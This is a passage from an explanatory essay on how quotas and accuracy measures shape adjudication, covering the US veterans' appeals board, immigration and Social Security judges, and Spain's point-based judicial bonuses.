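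GAO considered the test too strict. About 38 percent of the deficiencies recorded in fiscal 2001 concerned format, which included grammar and spelling. When the Board left these out, its accuracy for that year rose from 87 to 92 percent. GAO advised it to count only errors likely to make the court reverse or remand, and the VA agreed. The advice was sensible, since a misspelling matters far less than an overlooked medical opinion. But the change raised the score without improving any decisions, and reviewers now had to predict what a court would do.

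Reviewers were also told not to charge an error where competent adjudicators could reasonably differ. In the Board's example, a veteran says in one statement that he hurt his back in 1951 and in another that it was 1953. The judge may decide the discrepancy makes the veteran less believable, while the reviewer thinks it trivial. The reviewer would note the disagreement, but it would not lower the accuracy rate.

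The program randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions for review. If a reviewer found a legal error, the team sent the judge a memorandum, and the judge could correct the draft before it went to the veteran. The program therefore aimed both to measure accuracy and to reduce remands from the court.

### What the random draw revealed

Because the Board selected cases for review at random, researchers could test the second aim. The reviewed and unreviewed cases should be alike on average, apart from the review itself. If reviewers had instead chosen the most difficult files, the court might have sent those cases back more often even if the reviews had helped. This is a *natural experiment*, because the Board created the comparison for its own purposes and researchers used it later.

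In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared how often veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions, and how often the court remanded them, using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. They found that the review program had no appreciable effect on either rate, and they describe their estimates as precise.

The number of cases makes that plausible. Suppose reviewers read 30,000 of 600,000 decisions, and veterans appealed about a tenth of both the reviewed and the unreviewed decisions. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.35 percentage points between the two groups, so a fall in the appeal rate from 10 percent to 9 percent would have been easy to detect.

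The study tests the effect of reviewing a particular draft, which the memoranda were meant to improve. If judges wrote all their drafts more carefully because any of them might be selected for review, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved together, and the comparison would not detect that benefit.

Such a program could fail if judges ignored the memoranda or if reviewers wrote too few of them. Reviewers certainly wrote too few. With a reported accuracy of 94 percent, they recorded an error in only about one in 17 of the drafts they reviewed, and the rest would have gone out unchanged even if judges had followed every memorandum.

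David Ames, who co-wrote the study, had run the Board's quality review office. He told SIEPR, in *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, that he had come to suspect the office's work was not helping veterans. He later joined a law firm, so he was not a disinterested observer, but the random draw makes the result depend less on anyone's opinion of the Board.

*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by the same four researchers (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues), places the experiment in a longer history. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court case about welfare benefits, US law has relied on giving claimants court-like rights to make agency decisions accurate. Many scholars had come to think that internal quality programs would work better. After interviewing officials at three agencies and testing the Board's program, Ames and colleagues concluded that the Board had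 used it to reassure Congress. They recommend combining management inside the agency with court rulings and outside oversight.

### How the Board could report 94 percent

The accuracy rate comes from a sample of all the Board's decisions, including grants, while the court's remand rate covers only decisions that veterans appealed. In principle, this difference could explain the entire gap. If veterans appealed 8 of every 100 decisions and the court remanded 80 percent of those, it would remand about six. If those six were the only faulty decisions among the 100, the Board would indeed be 94 percent accurate.

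But in that case, reviewers should have caught most of the faulty decisions in their sample, and the court should rarely have objected to the decisions they found free of error. Instead, the court sent back about three-quarters of those decisions when veterans appealed them. Veterans also appealed them about as often as unreviewed decisions.

The main reason is what reviewers counted as an error. SIEPR reports that reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same appealed decisions. Some difference is to be expected, because the court hears from lawyers whose job is to find mistakes. But the program was expressly meant to reduce remands, among other goals, so its reviewers had good reason to apply a standard close to the court's.

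The reviewers also worked for the Board, whose performance the accuracy figure was meant to measure. A 1993 federal law requires agencies to set performance goals and report their results, and the Board cited its accuracy of 91 to 95 percent in annual reports and at congressional hearings. Ho told SIEPR that such measures affect the Board's funding. Each error a reviewer recorded could help a veteran but also lowered the Board's score. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that this conflict made the program ineffective, probably by design.

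The VA's general counsel had questioned the Board's accuracy rates as early as 2010 because the court was remanding so many cases.

The Board measured quality separately, a remedy that follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and drew its sample fairly. But it also decided what counted as an error, so it could keep its quality score high while output rose.

### GAO's audit in 2023

GAO reviewed the Board again in *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023). By then the Board had a new review office and two sets of cases, because a new appeals law had taken effect in 2019 while older appeals continued under the previous rules. The office sampled about 300 drafts a month. The Board puts the sampling error in the resulting yearly accuracy rate at about 1.5 percentage points.

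The standard was still lenient. Reviewers looked for "undebatable" errors, and the office could send a judge a memorandum only if its chief and most of its attorneys agreed that the decision contained one. The judge could then correct the error, ask for reconsideration or do nothing. The Board didn't track which of these judges did, so it could not know how many decisions went to veterans with errors it had already found. GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 decisions in the newer system contained errors in fiscal 2022, unless judges had fixed them.

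The results for that year depend heavily on what counts as an error and which decisions are included. Liermann gave figures from both the Board and the court.

| Fiscal 2022 | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found no error, older system | Random sample of drafts | 94.7% |
| Reviewers found no error, newer system | Random sample of drafts | 91.9% |
| Clear error that changed the outcome | More than 3,400 sampled drafts, both systems | 4 errors |
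| Court affirmed the Board | 8,164 appeals decided | 5% |
| Court reversed or remanded at least part | 8,164 appeals decided | 84% |

The Board could have claimed 99.9 percent accuracy if only clear errors that changed the outcome counted. The court's results look much worse, but the court was mainly objecting to the quality of the Board's reasons, not to outcomes. About three-quarters of the remand reasons that GAO analyzed concerned an inadequate explanation of the Board's findings.

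GAO also found that the Board could not fully support its figures. One official calculated the accuracy rates without written procedures, and nobody checked the work. For cases in the newer system, the official calculated the rates by hand from two sources. The Board had lost the original data for fiscal 2019 and 2020, and when staff reconstructed the missing records from old memoranda and emails, the results did not match the reported rates. For 2020, one version of the Board's error log listed 208 errors and another listed 199, and officials couldn't explain the difference.

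The Board had not studied why the court kept sending cases back, even though these cases made up almost 14 percent of its workload in fiscal 2022. It also had not studied unnecessary remands to regional offices, the most common error its reviewers found in the newer system. These remands made up 31 percent of the errors in fiscal 2020 to 2022. Officials thought some judges were applying the old rules because they mistakenly believed this helped veterans.

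### The Board's defense and what it changed

The Board replied that remands are a poor measure of its judges. In most remanded cases, lawyers for the veteran and the VA agree in mediation that the case should go back, and the court's clerk approves their request without a judge ruling on the decision. The Board described these agreements as the subjective opinion of litigants about whether its reasons were adequate, a standard the statute does not define. It also pointed out that the law sometimes changes after a decision and that the court reverses the Board in only one or two dozen of the 7,000 to 9,000 appeals filed each year.

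The rarity of reversals is a fair point, since a remand doesn't show that the veteran should have won. The argument about litigants is weaker, because one of them is the VA. Court officials told GAO that in these agreements the VA generally admits that it made a factual or legal error, or that it needs more information before deciding.

The Board also noted that veterans leave more than 92 percent of its decisions unappealed. But as mentioned earlier, errors in the Board's own cases were about as common in unappealed cases as in the whole caseload.

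GAO recommended that the Board write down how it calculates accuracy and involve more than one official, track what judges do with the memoranda, plan how to study the causes of errors and remands, and look for ways to evaluate consistency between judges. The Board agreed to the first three, at least in principle. It rejected the fourth, saying that judges must be free to apply the law to each case without pressure. GAO replied that it wanted a study that could guide training and did not want to force judges to agree. It had first recommended measuring consistency across the VA in 2002.

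After the audit, the Board reported that since January 2024 more than one official has worked on the accuracy rate and its budget office has reviewed the calculation. By June 2024, judges had to say in writing whether they accepted a reviewer's finding and were correcting the error. The Board also consulted the Social Security Administration about tools for tracing the causes of mistakes. None of these steps makes the definition of an error stricter. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the web page where the office tracks its recommendations, recorded the steps in 2024 and listed all four recommendations as still open.

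### The drive to clear first-level claims

The VBA, whose regional offices make the first decision on a claim, has since faced the same dispute. According to NOTUS, its backlog of claims pending for more than 125 days fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000 in 2026. Higher targets were not the only cause, because the VBA had earlier hired thousands of claims processors, and its total inventory had already fallen by nearly half before the Trump administration took office in January 2025.

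Employees who miss their production targets can be put on an improvement plan that may lead to dismissal. Employees must also spend 80 percent of their working hours on cases, with no allowance for training or computer failures. A quick denial lowers the backlog figure even if the veteran contests it, because the waiting time is counted from zero again when the veteran appeals.

One veteran, Paul Rushing, received a denial letter that cited a medical opinion his doctor had never given and discussed conditions unrelated to his claim. He believes someone copied the text from another veteran's letter. When he sent a further note from a VA doctor, the VBA denied the claim again within days without assessing it. A veterans' lawyer told NOTUS that some overworked staff also have an incentive to approve whatever an AI tool has cleared.

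The frequency of such mistakes is harder to determine. The share of claims denied rose from 35 percent in fiscal 2024 to 39 percent in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, and the number of pending requests for a second review within the VBA doubled after January 2025. Either increase could reflect more errors, but the mix of claims may have changed, and faster decisions produce more requests for review. By the VBA's own figures, about 83 percent of claims are free of error, up from about 79 percent in 2024.

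An official in the VA inspector general's office said that the VBA looks for errors with a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any departure from policy or law and find more. She did not give a rate, so the VBA's improvement could be real even if its accuracy is overstated, as long as its reviewers used the same checklist throughout.

Mistakes at the regional offices also create work for the Board, whose attorneys have a higher quota of their own. In a survey commissioned by their union, about 97 percent said the new quota made factual or legal errors more likely, and 93 percent said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review of each appeal. The union opposes the quota, so the survey is better evidence of how attorneys work than of how many decisions are wrong.

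One Board attorney described colleagues who stop reading when they find the first mistake and remand the case, leaving any other mistakes for someone else to find. This lets them finish cases sooner, but the regional office may correct only that first mistake. Under the newer rules, the case doesn't return to the Board automatically, so a veteran who still disagrees has to file another appeal.

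## US immigration and Social Security judges: numerical case targets

The Board of Veterans' Appeals left the court's remands out of its accuracy rate, but in 2018 the US immigration courts made remands part of each judge's rating, along with a target of 700 completed cases a year.

Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone and whether that person qualifies for asylum or other protection. They work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), an agency within the Justice Department. Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and some cases go on to the federal courts. If a person misses a hearing, the judge must usually order removal *in absentia*, which ends the case without anyone hearing that person's side.

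### Three tests for each judge

By 2018 the immigration courts had a backlog of more than 650,000 cases. GAO had advised EOIR to set goals for completing cases and to analyze the causes of some *continuances*, or postponed hearings, as quoted in Mother Jones' *Sessions* (2018). EOIR's director sent judges the new rating plan in an email, *Immigration Judge Performance Metrics* (2018).

| | Satisfactory | Needs improvement | Unsatisfactory |
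|---|---|---|---|
| Cases completed in a year | 700 | More than 560 but fewer than 700 | Fewer than 560 |
| Remand rate | Under 15% | 15–20% | Over 20% |
| Six deadlines | Meets at least half and is unsatisfactory on none | Misses more than half but is unsatisfactory on none | Unsatisfactory on any one |

Two of the deadlines ran from the *merits hearing*, at which the judge hears the evidence. Judges had to decide 85 percent of detained people's cases within three days of that hearing, and 85 percent of other cases within ten. They also had to rule on 85 percent of motions within 20 days. The other three deadlines required judges to finish a hearing on the first date set for it. This applied to 95 percent of merits hearings, 90 percent of hearings on release from detention, and every review of an asylum officer's finding that someone had no credible fear of persecution.

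The plan took effect on 1 October 2018, and EOIR withdrew it on 19 October 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

EOIR's plan did not weight its measures or combine them into a total score. A satisfactory judge had to pass all three tests, so extra output could not make up for too many remands. Suppose one judge completes 1,400 cases with 21 percent remanded, and another completes 700 with 10 percent remanded. If EOIR had divided each result by its target and averaged the two, the first judge would have scored 1.46 and the second 1.03. Under the plan's thresholds, however, the first judge is unsatisfactory and the second passes.

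Thresholds still leave room for gaming. A judge with a remand rate of 5 percent can rush her decisions until the rate reaches 14 percent without affecting her rating. A judge who has finished 650 cases by September has a strong reason to pick short ones. Decision deadlines start at the merits hearing, so they exclude the years someone may have waited for it.

The plan also doesn't define the remand rate. If EOIR divided remands by all completed cases, a judge with 110 remands and 700 completions would fail with a rate of 15.7 percent. With 50 more in absentia orders and no more remands, her rate would drop to 14.7 percent and she would pass. The patent office's error rate has the same weakness.

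### What judges did under the quota

In the plan's first year, 378 of 380 judges missed at least one requirement, according to *Immigration Judges Quotas and Deadlines Data Analysis FY 2019*, a summary by the judges' union, the National Association of Immigration Judges. Thirty-seven percent of judges completed at least 700 cases. Completions ranged from 36 to 2,087, partly because judges handle very different kinds of cases. Eighty-three percent had a remand rate below 15 percent, but only six judges finished 95 percent of their merits hearings on the first date.

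About 70 percent of judges finished fewer than three-quarters of their merits hearings on the first date, a rate the plan defined as unsatisfactory. Unless the union's figures include many cases that the plan excused, most judges should have failed on this deadline alone. Yet EOIR's acting director later wrote that nearly all judges had received the highest rating in past evaluations. Supervisors may not have applied the thresholds as written, although she did not say which years she meant.

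The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from a study that a group of political scientists summarized for ProMarket, an online economics publication. They followed 335 judges who heard cases both before and after October 2018. They matched each later decision with earlier ones by the same judge, in the same place and with the same recorded case characteristics, such as the person's nationality and whether they had a lawyer.

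| | Year before | Year after | Estimated effect after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings that ended in an in absentia order | 13.4% | 18.3% | About 1 point |
| Cases decided on the merits that ended in removal | 30.7% | 38.8% | 2.2 points |

The estimated effects are much smaller than the raw increases, so a change in the mix of cases probably explains much of the rise. The effects still amount to about 5,000 more in absentia orders and nearly 7,000 more removals on the merits in a year. In absentia orders suit a judge under this plan particularly well, because they are quick and the person can't appeal them directly.

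The effect also differed by party. Judges who were registered Democrats ordered removal on the merits 3.6 points more often, with no clear change among Republicans. If the quota had only made judges hurry, both groups should have changed. Judges may have taken it as a sign of which outcomes the administration wanted, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions had also been telling them. The study can't separate the quota's effect from the effect of that message, or show whether the earlier or the later decisions were more often correct.

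There is much less evidence on continuances. The union's figures show that judges still often failed to finish hearings on the first date in the quota's first year, but the figures include no earlier year for comparison. In July 2017, the chief immigration judge had also issued guidance on when to grant continuances, as the New York City Bar Association's *Quotas in Immigration Courts Would Be Neither Efficient Nor Just* notes. Any drop in continuances after October 2018 could therefore have come from the guidance, the quota or both. The union's remand figures also lack an earlier year, so they don't show whether the quota raised or lowered remands.

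EOIR did not fill these gaps. GAO's *Immigration Courts*, published in 2023, found that the agency had never evaluated its appraisal program for judges.

### Nine targets for whole courts

EOIR returned to numerical targets on 12 September 2025. *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025), a memorandum from the agency's acting director, set nine targets, which are listed in its Appendix A.

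| Work | Target |
|---|---|
| Removal cases, person in detention | 95% completed within 60 days |
| Removal cases, person not in detention | 95% completed within 365 days |
| Motions | 95% decided within 30 days |
| Requests to review detention | 95% completed within 5 days |
| Merits hearings | 95% completed on the first scheduled date |
| Reviews of asylum officers' fear findings | 100% within 7 or 10 days, depending on the type |
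| Expedited asylum cases | 100% by the deadline in the statute |
| Removal cases of people in the prison hearing program | 95% completed before release |
| Electronic and paper records | 100% accurate and complete |

The first two targets exclude cases that a judge can't yet finish for certain legal reasons, such as a pending application at another agency. A removal case counts as complete when the judge makes a decision that ends it in that court. That can be a removal order, permission to leave voluntarily, termination of the case or a grant of protection. Shelving a case without deciding it (*administrative closure*) does not count.

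Only the last of the nine targets concerns quality at all, and it covers record-keeping. None measures whether decisions are correct, whether the reasons hold up or how often a higher body sends cases back (the remand rate). The 2018 plan did include the remand rate. Owen reminds supervisors to make sure that judges decide impartially and lawfully, but sets no target for this.

A remand can help a court's figures. The clock for a removal case starts when the government files it and restarts if the Board of Immigration Appeals sends it back. A court that decides a case badly in 50 days meets the target, and can meet it again by deciding the same case within 60 days of the remand.

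### Courts or judges

The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) opposes the targets. Its *America Needs Independent, Fair, and Efficient Immigration Courts* (2026) describes them as goals imposed on judges. Owen's memorandum contradicts this description. Owen writes that the measures are "not intended to apply specifically to any individual employee" and that EOIR is not bringing back individual measures for judges "at the present time".

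The distinction between court targets and targets for individual judges means little in a court with one judge. GAO counted three such courts in February 2023, in Honolulu, Saipan and Imperial, California. In larger courts, pressure to meet the targets can come from the judges' supervisors, the assistant chief immigration judges, who must track the results. In 2022 EOIR added similar court measures to these supervisors' appraisals and expected them to meet the standards at least 80 percent of the time. This gives supervisors good reason to press judges whose results lower the court's.

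Owen argues that the 700-case standard was never unreasonable. In fiscal 2024, with no quota in force, 735 judges completed 704,514 cases, an average of about 958 each. That is good evidence that judges can complete 700 cases a year, but it doesn't show that 700 is reasonable for a judge who mostly hears contested asylum claims. The head of the judges' union told Long (2018), an Associated Press reporter, that the quota left about two and a half hours per case, when an asylum case can involve hundreds of pages and hours of testimony.

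### One year for new cases, 636 days for the rest

AILA calls the one-year target for people outside detention mathematically impossible, because cases had been pending for an average of 636 days in December 2025. AILA attributes this figure to the memorandum, but the memorandum was issued three months earlier and does not contain the figure.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. As the Migration Policy Institute's *Crisis in the Courts* explains, an average pending time of this kind is the average age of open cases. It doesn't show how long courts take to finish a case. The memorandum applies only to new cases and to those that a court reopens, puts back on its calendar or receives on remand, so a court could finish all its new cases within a year while the average age of its old ones kept rising.

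EOIR (2025) reported 722,000 completions in the first 11 months of fiscal 2025 and just under 3.75 million cases still pending. At that rate, the courts would need nearly five years to clear the backlog even if no new cases arrived. A court with such a backlog can meet the one-year target only by hearing new cases before older ones. The English eye clinic did much the same when it cancelled follow-up appointments to see new patients on time. Owen says EOIR will track the age of older cases and may set measures for them later.

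### What the targets can't explain

EOIR announced its record output on 4 September 2025, eight days before the memorandum, so the new targets did not produce it. They also did not cause the fall in asylum grants, since AILA reports that judges were already granting asylum at half the previous year's rate by August.

Other policies were changing the results at the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Immigration Court Data* (2026) counts 767,398 initial decisions in fiscal 2025, of which 27 percent were dismissals or terminations. An unknown number of these occurred because the Department of Homeland Security was ending court cases so that it could deport people through a faster process without a hearing. Another 306,557 decisions, or 40 percent, were in absentia removal orders. AILA says that such orders rose by nearly 40 percent in 2025 because arrests at courthouses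 frightened people away from their hearings.

The number of immigration judges also fell, from 735 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 557 at the end of December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026). Some retired early or resigned, and the administration fired others, nearly 100 in 2025 by AILA's count. Judges who have seen colleagues fired may well decide cases differently, whatever their court's targets are.

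Dallin Lykins, an Indiana immigration lawyer, noticed an effect soon after the memorandum. He told The Indiana Lawyer that judges had less time for each hearing (*Immigration courts given 'performance metrics'*). But a shortage of judges would also shorten hearings.

EOIR's public list of statistics, *Workload and Adjudication Statistics*, updated in May 2026, has no series on remand rates or on results against the nine targets. AILA says that a regulation issued in February 2026 requires the Board of Immigration Appeals to dismiss an appeal unless a majority of its permanent members votes within ten days to hear it. Such a rule would lower the remand rate even if judges' decisions got worse, so the rate may become a less informative measure of their quality.

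### Social Security's goal of 500 to 700 decisions

The Social Security Administration can't rate its *administrative law judges*, who hear appeals from people whose disability claims the agency has refused. A federal statute exempts these judges from performance appraisal to protect their independence. Even so, the agency has long tried to influence their output. In 1981, judges were already complaining that its productivity drives broke this law, according to GAO's *Social Security Administration Policies for Managing Its Administrative Law Judges* (1981).

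In October 2007 Social Security's chief administrative law judge set a goal of 500 to 700 "legally sufficient decisions" a year for each judge. At the time, 56 percent of judges were deciding fewer than 500. The share who met the goal was 38 percent in 2016, 81 percent in 2019 and 18 percent in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted hearings. In a GAO survey, 87 percent of judges called the goal too high, according to an article republished by NOSSCR, an organization of claimants' representatives.

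The judges' union sued, arguing that the goal was really a quota and that it interfered with judges' independence. The union said a quota pushes judges toward paying benefits, because granting a claim, which nobody appeals, takes less time than writing a denial that can withstand an appeal.

Posner (2015), in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, rejected the judges' suit for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. He accepted that there was evidence that the busiest judges also granted more claims. But the agency had not set the goal to increase grants, and he held that the law the judges relied on gave no remedy for an unintended effect of a genuine production quota. He compared the judges to a poultry worker who has to debone chickens faster, and whose work gets worse but who nobody would say has lost his independence. He added that an order limiting every hearing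 to 15 minutes might raise a constitutional problem.

Judge Ripple agreed with the result but not the reasoning, because that reasoning would force courts to decide whether an agency had acted in good faith. Nou (2019), in *Dismissing Decisional Independence Suits*, also thinks courts should stay out, since the judges' complaint is about how to manage an agency and involves political trade-offs. The goal could still be harmful, and Posner's analogy assumes that at some point a higher quota makes the work worse.

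The two groups of judges faced pressure in opposite directions, because the fast outcome is a grant in Social Security cases but often a removal order in immigration court. A quota will therefore probably bias decisions toward the outcome that takes the least work and is least likely to be sent back on appeal.

### The cost of waiting

The agencies reply that slow decisions harm people too. *OIG Promotes ALJ Production Standards* (2008), a blog post, quotes the Social Security Administration's inspector general, who wanted the agency to hold slow judges to account so that claimants would get decisions as soon as possible. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) likewise promises "timely justice" for both sides.

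This argument is serious because delay is worst for the people who ought to win. A disabled worker who can't earn a wage may have little to live on until a judge rules, and someone with a good asylum claim can't apply for permanent residence until a year after winning it. A person with a weak asylum claim benefits from delay, because each month of it is another month in the country. But the people who ought to win are also the people a hurried denial harms most.

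### The Huntington judge

David Daugherty was a Social Security judge in Huntington, West Virginia, for more than 20 years. The Washington Times (2013) reported that he had the third-highest case count, which made him one of the agency's best judges by output alone. At one stage he approved 99 percent of his cases.

Daugherty also took cash from Eric Conn, a Kentucky disability lawyer. When he pleaded guilty in 2017 to receiving illegal gratuities, he admitted accepting more than $609,000 from Conn in about 3,100 cases between November 2004 and April 2011. That is just under $200 a case, based on the Justice Department's figures.

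Daugherty used the office computer system to assign Conn's cases to himself. Jamie Slone, an employee who took his calls at the law firm, testified that he phoned each month with the names of 30 to 50 claimants and the word "mental" or "physical" for each one (*Testimony of Jamie Slone*, 2013). Senate investigators concluded that he then approved hundreds of claims on manufactured medical evidence. Thirty to 50 claimants a month gave him 360 to 600 decisions a year from Conn's clients alone, enough to meet most or all of the agency's minimum of 500.

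The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *New Report Finds Abuse of Disability Insurance System* says that the Senate's report and hearing linked the misconduct to pressure to cut the backlog. The payments began almost three years before the 2007 goal, so the goal can't have started the misconduct. But an agency short of decisions had little reason to question a judge who produced so many. Two women told the Senate that they had tried to raise the alarm about the favors Conn received (Anchorage Daily News, 2013). The inspector general's office received a referral about the two men in February 2011, more than six years after the first payment.

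Appeals didn't help either. The agency had calculated a quality score for each judge from the share of appealed decisions that its Appeals Council found to be supported. But claimants can't appeal full approvals, as SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Decisional Quality* explains. The score therefore covered almost none of Daugherty's work when he was approving 99 percent of his cases.

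### Reviews of approvals and outliers

The agency now reviews some judges' decisions before it pays the benefit, which can stop a wrongful grant in time, and reviews others afterward. If a judge's figures look unusual, a quality division can conduct a *focused review* of that judge's work. Managers look for unusual approval or denial rates and also check remands and the number of hearings held, so very high output can now draw scrutiny as well as praise.

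The inspector general has also looked for other judges with figures like Daugherty's. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) covered 44 judges who had decided many cases and approved at least 85 percent of them in two or more years between 2007 and 2013. A sample of their approvals included some that they should not have granted. The agency took administrative action on 15 of the 44.

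An unusual approval rate is a reason to read a judge's files, but it doesn't show that the decisions are wrong. In fiscal 2010 judges' approval rates ranged from 9 to 99 percent, and a judge near the bottom may be refusing people who qualify. The SSA Office of the Inspector General therefore selected 12 judges with low rates and 12 with high ones. By fiscal 2016 nine of the 24 had left the agency, and six still had some of the highest or lowest rates in the country. In its follow-up, the office found that the agency had carried out focused reviews of ten of the 24. The agency can respond to such a review with training, a directive or discipline, but it still can't rate the judge.

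## Spanish judges: bonuses for units of work

Spanish law lets the state raise or cut a judge's pay according to output, whereas US law stops the Social Security Administration from rating its judges. Targets like the US immigration courts' 700 cases a year give a judge the same credit for a short case as for a long one. To avoid this, Spain's judicial council, which governs the country's judges, gave each type of case a value in points, with one point representing roughly an hour of a judge's time.

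### A value for each type of case

Spain's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, had used workload standards since 1989, at first to work out how many judges each court needed. An annex to its first regulation on bonuses, the *Acuerdo de 3 de diciembre de 2003* (2003), explains the version the council approved in 2000. The council started from a working year of 1,760 hours and subtracted 110 for training and idle time. For a civil court of first instance, it subtracted another 400 for work that it did not score, such as enforcing judgments and dealing with lawyers and the public. The remaining 1,250 hours became the judge's yearly benchmark, in points.

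$$\text{Output} = \frac{\text{sum over all types of (cases decided} \times \text{points per case)}}{\text{benchmark}} \times 100$$

These are some of the values from 2000. Like the US patent office's counts, they reward steps in a procedure.

| Work | Points |
|---|---|
| Civil claim for a large sum | 12 |
| Lesser civil claim | 4.25 |
| Contested divorce | 3.25 |
| Divorce by consent | 0.5 |
| Judgment on a worker's dismissal | 3.5 |
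| Approving a settlement in a labor case | 0.5 |
| Ordinary criminal investigation, sent up for trial | 3 |
| The same investigation, not sent up | None of its own |

The council set these values by timing a group of judges at work and asking judges in selected courts how they divided their time. The values are averages because the council considered it impossible to measure every case, but a judge could apply for extra credit for an exceptionally demanding case.

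The averages were not very stable. In an earlier table from 1999, a lesser civil claim was worth 3.25 points toward a yearly benchmark of 1,320. A judge who decided 100 of these claims therefore met 25 percent of her benchmark under the earlier table and 34 percent under the later one.

The points began to affect pay after Spain passed *Ley 15/2003, de 26 de mayo, reguladora del régimen retributivo* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2003). Judges who beat their benchmark by 20 percent over half a year would receive a bonus of 5 to 10 percent of their fixed pay. Those who fell below 80 percent of the benchmark through their own fault would lose 5 percent. Judges were excused for illness, an understaffed court or a shortage of cases. From 2004 the council paid a 5 percent bonus, using new point tables it had adopted in October 2003, but it never imposed the cut.

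The formula has no term for quality. In the law's preamble, the legislators treated handling cases promptly as in itself a sign that courts were meeting the public's demand for quality. The council had similarly written in 2000 that a decision within a reasonable time was one of the main requirements of quality, and that other factors could be included once Spain had enough judges.

### More judges just over the line

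*Performance Pay and Judicial Production* (Bagues and Esteve-Volart, 2017) found that the scheme increased average output and the number of judges who passed the 120 percent threshold, but led the most productive judges to produce less. *Formula over Function?* (Contini, Mohr and Velicogna, 2014) reports the estimates from a 2010 draft of the same study, which compared the first half of 2003 with the second half of 2005.

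Output rose by 7 percent and costs by 2 percent. Most of the growth in the group above 120 percent of their benchmark came from judges who finished just past that mark, the threshold effect described earlier. The number of judges producing more than 160 percent fell by about a quarter. A small cluster of judges also finished around 100 percent, although reaching that level earned nothing. Bagues and Esteve-Volart suggest that some judges had adjusted their work to what the council now seemed to expect.

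The first half of 2003 is a reasonable baseline. The council later certified that half-year for bonuses too, but most of it had passed before the law was signed on 26 May. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and the scheme covered judges across the country, so a change in the flow of cases or in court procedure could account for part of the 7 percent. The new tables of October 2003 also complicate the comparison, because a judge's points could change when her work did not.

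The clustering is harder to attribute to a general rise in workload, because such a rise would not make judges stop just above the threshold for a bonus.

These estimates all measure output, so they do not show whether the extra judgments were as sound as the old ones or whether judges at 160 percent had been careful.

### Why the most productive judges slowed down

Bagues and Esteve-Volart think the fall at the top is consistent with weaker *intrinsic motivation*, the satisfaction people take in the work itself. A judge who had been proud of clearing her docket may take less pride in it when the council pays her for it. Contini and colleagues also find this plausible, and argue that economic self-interest can't explain the fall, since nobody earned anything by producing less.

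The bonus stopped at 120 percent, so nobody had a financial reason to go further. This is the simplest rival explanation for why fewer judges went past 160 percent than in early 2003, but something else must have changed, because they had no financial reason to do so then either.

The standard itself could have been the reason. Once the council had defined 120 percent as excellent, a judge at 160 percent might reasonably conclude that she was working too much. In 2000, the council had proposed that any future bonus should stop growing at an optimal output, because a judge beyond that point would be working more than was prudent. If each point took an hour, a civil judge at 160 percent would spend 2,000 hours a year on scored cases. Unscored work and training would bring her total to 2,510 hours, compared with the standard year of 1,760. Such a judge is either working very long weeks or spending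 much less time on each case than the council's averages allow. If she is spending less time on each case, slowing down might improve her decisions.

Self-interest may also explain more than Contini and colleagues allow. The council assessed each half-year separately, and surplus points did not carry over. A judge who produced 160 percent in one half and 80 in the next earned one bonus. If she held back some of the first half's judgments until the second, she would score 120 both times and earn two. If many judges did this, fewer would score above 160 percent and more would score just above 120, with no loss of output. Some litigants, however, would wait months longer for a judgment that was nearly ready. Following the same judges over several half-years would show how much of the fall came from such shifting.

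### When one outcome earns more than the other

Spanish lawyers soon suspected that the scheme was also changing how judges decided cases. In *La perniciosa influencia de las retribuciones variables de los jueces*, Doménech Pascual (2008) built a theoretical model to explain this rumored effect and compared the model with some data.

In its simplest form, the argument compares what a judge gains from two possible decisions with what each one costs her. Suppose decision A earns *p*<sub>A</sub> points and takes *h*<sub>A</sub> hours, and decision B earns *p*<sub>B</sub> and takes *h*<sub>B</sub>. If she believes B is right, the scheme tips her toward A when

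$$v\,(p_A - p_B) > k\,(h_A - h_B) + m$$

Here *v* is the value of a point to the judge, *k* is the burden of an hour's work, and *m* is her reluctance to decide against her own view of the law. For most judges in a clear case, *m* is presumably far too large for a 5 percent bonus to outweigh. In a doubtful case, *m* is close to zero because she can defend either decision, and the points may determine her decision without her noticing.

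The points for criminal investigations in the table gave judges an incentive to send suspects to trial. In Spain an investigating judge gathers the evidence and then decides whether the suspect should stand trial before another court. Sending the case to trial earned 3 points and dropping it earned none, even if the investigation had been just as long. The council knew that some complex investigations never reach trial, so it multiplied the points for cases sent to trial by 1.05 to cover those investigations too. This balanced the total for an average court, but it raised the reward for sending each case to trial to 3.15 points.

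The benchmark was 1,450 points a year, or 725 in half a year, so an investigating judge at 118 percent was 14.5 points short of the bonus. Sending five more cases to trial would make up the difference. The pay scheme that followed also rewarded sending a case to trial more than dropping it, and an unjustified trial harms the defendant, even one who is acquitted.

Two other examples, which Doménech Pascual examined in a later book, involve work that judges might put off or avoid:

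- *Joining cases.* If ten dismissed workers sue the same employer on the same grounds, hearing them together saves everyone time. But ten separate judgments earned 35 points and a single one 3.5. The council's 2003 regulation partly fixed this for labor courts by letting judges claim extra credit for joined cases, up to what they would have earned separately.
- *Enforcing criminal sentences.* An ordinary criminal court had 400 hours a year set aside for enforcement and other unscored work. A judge at exactly 100 percent who moved 250 of those hours to writing judgments would reach 120 percent and collect the bonus, while convicted people waited to begin their sentences.

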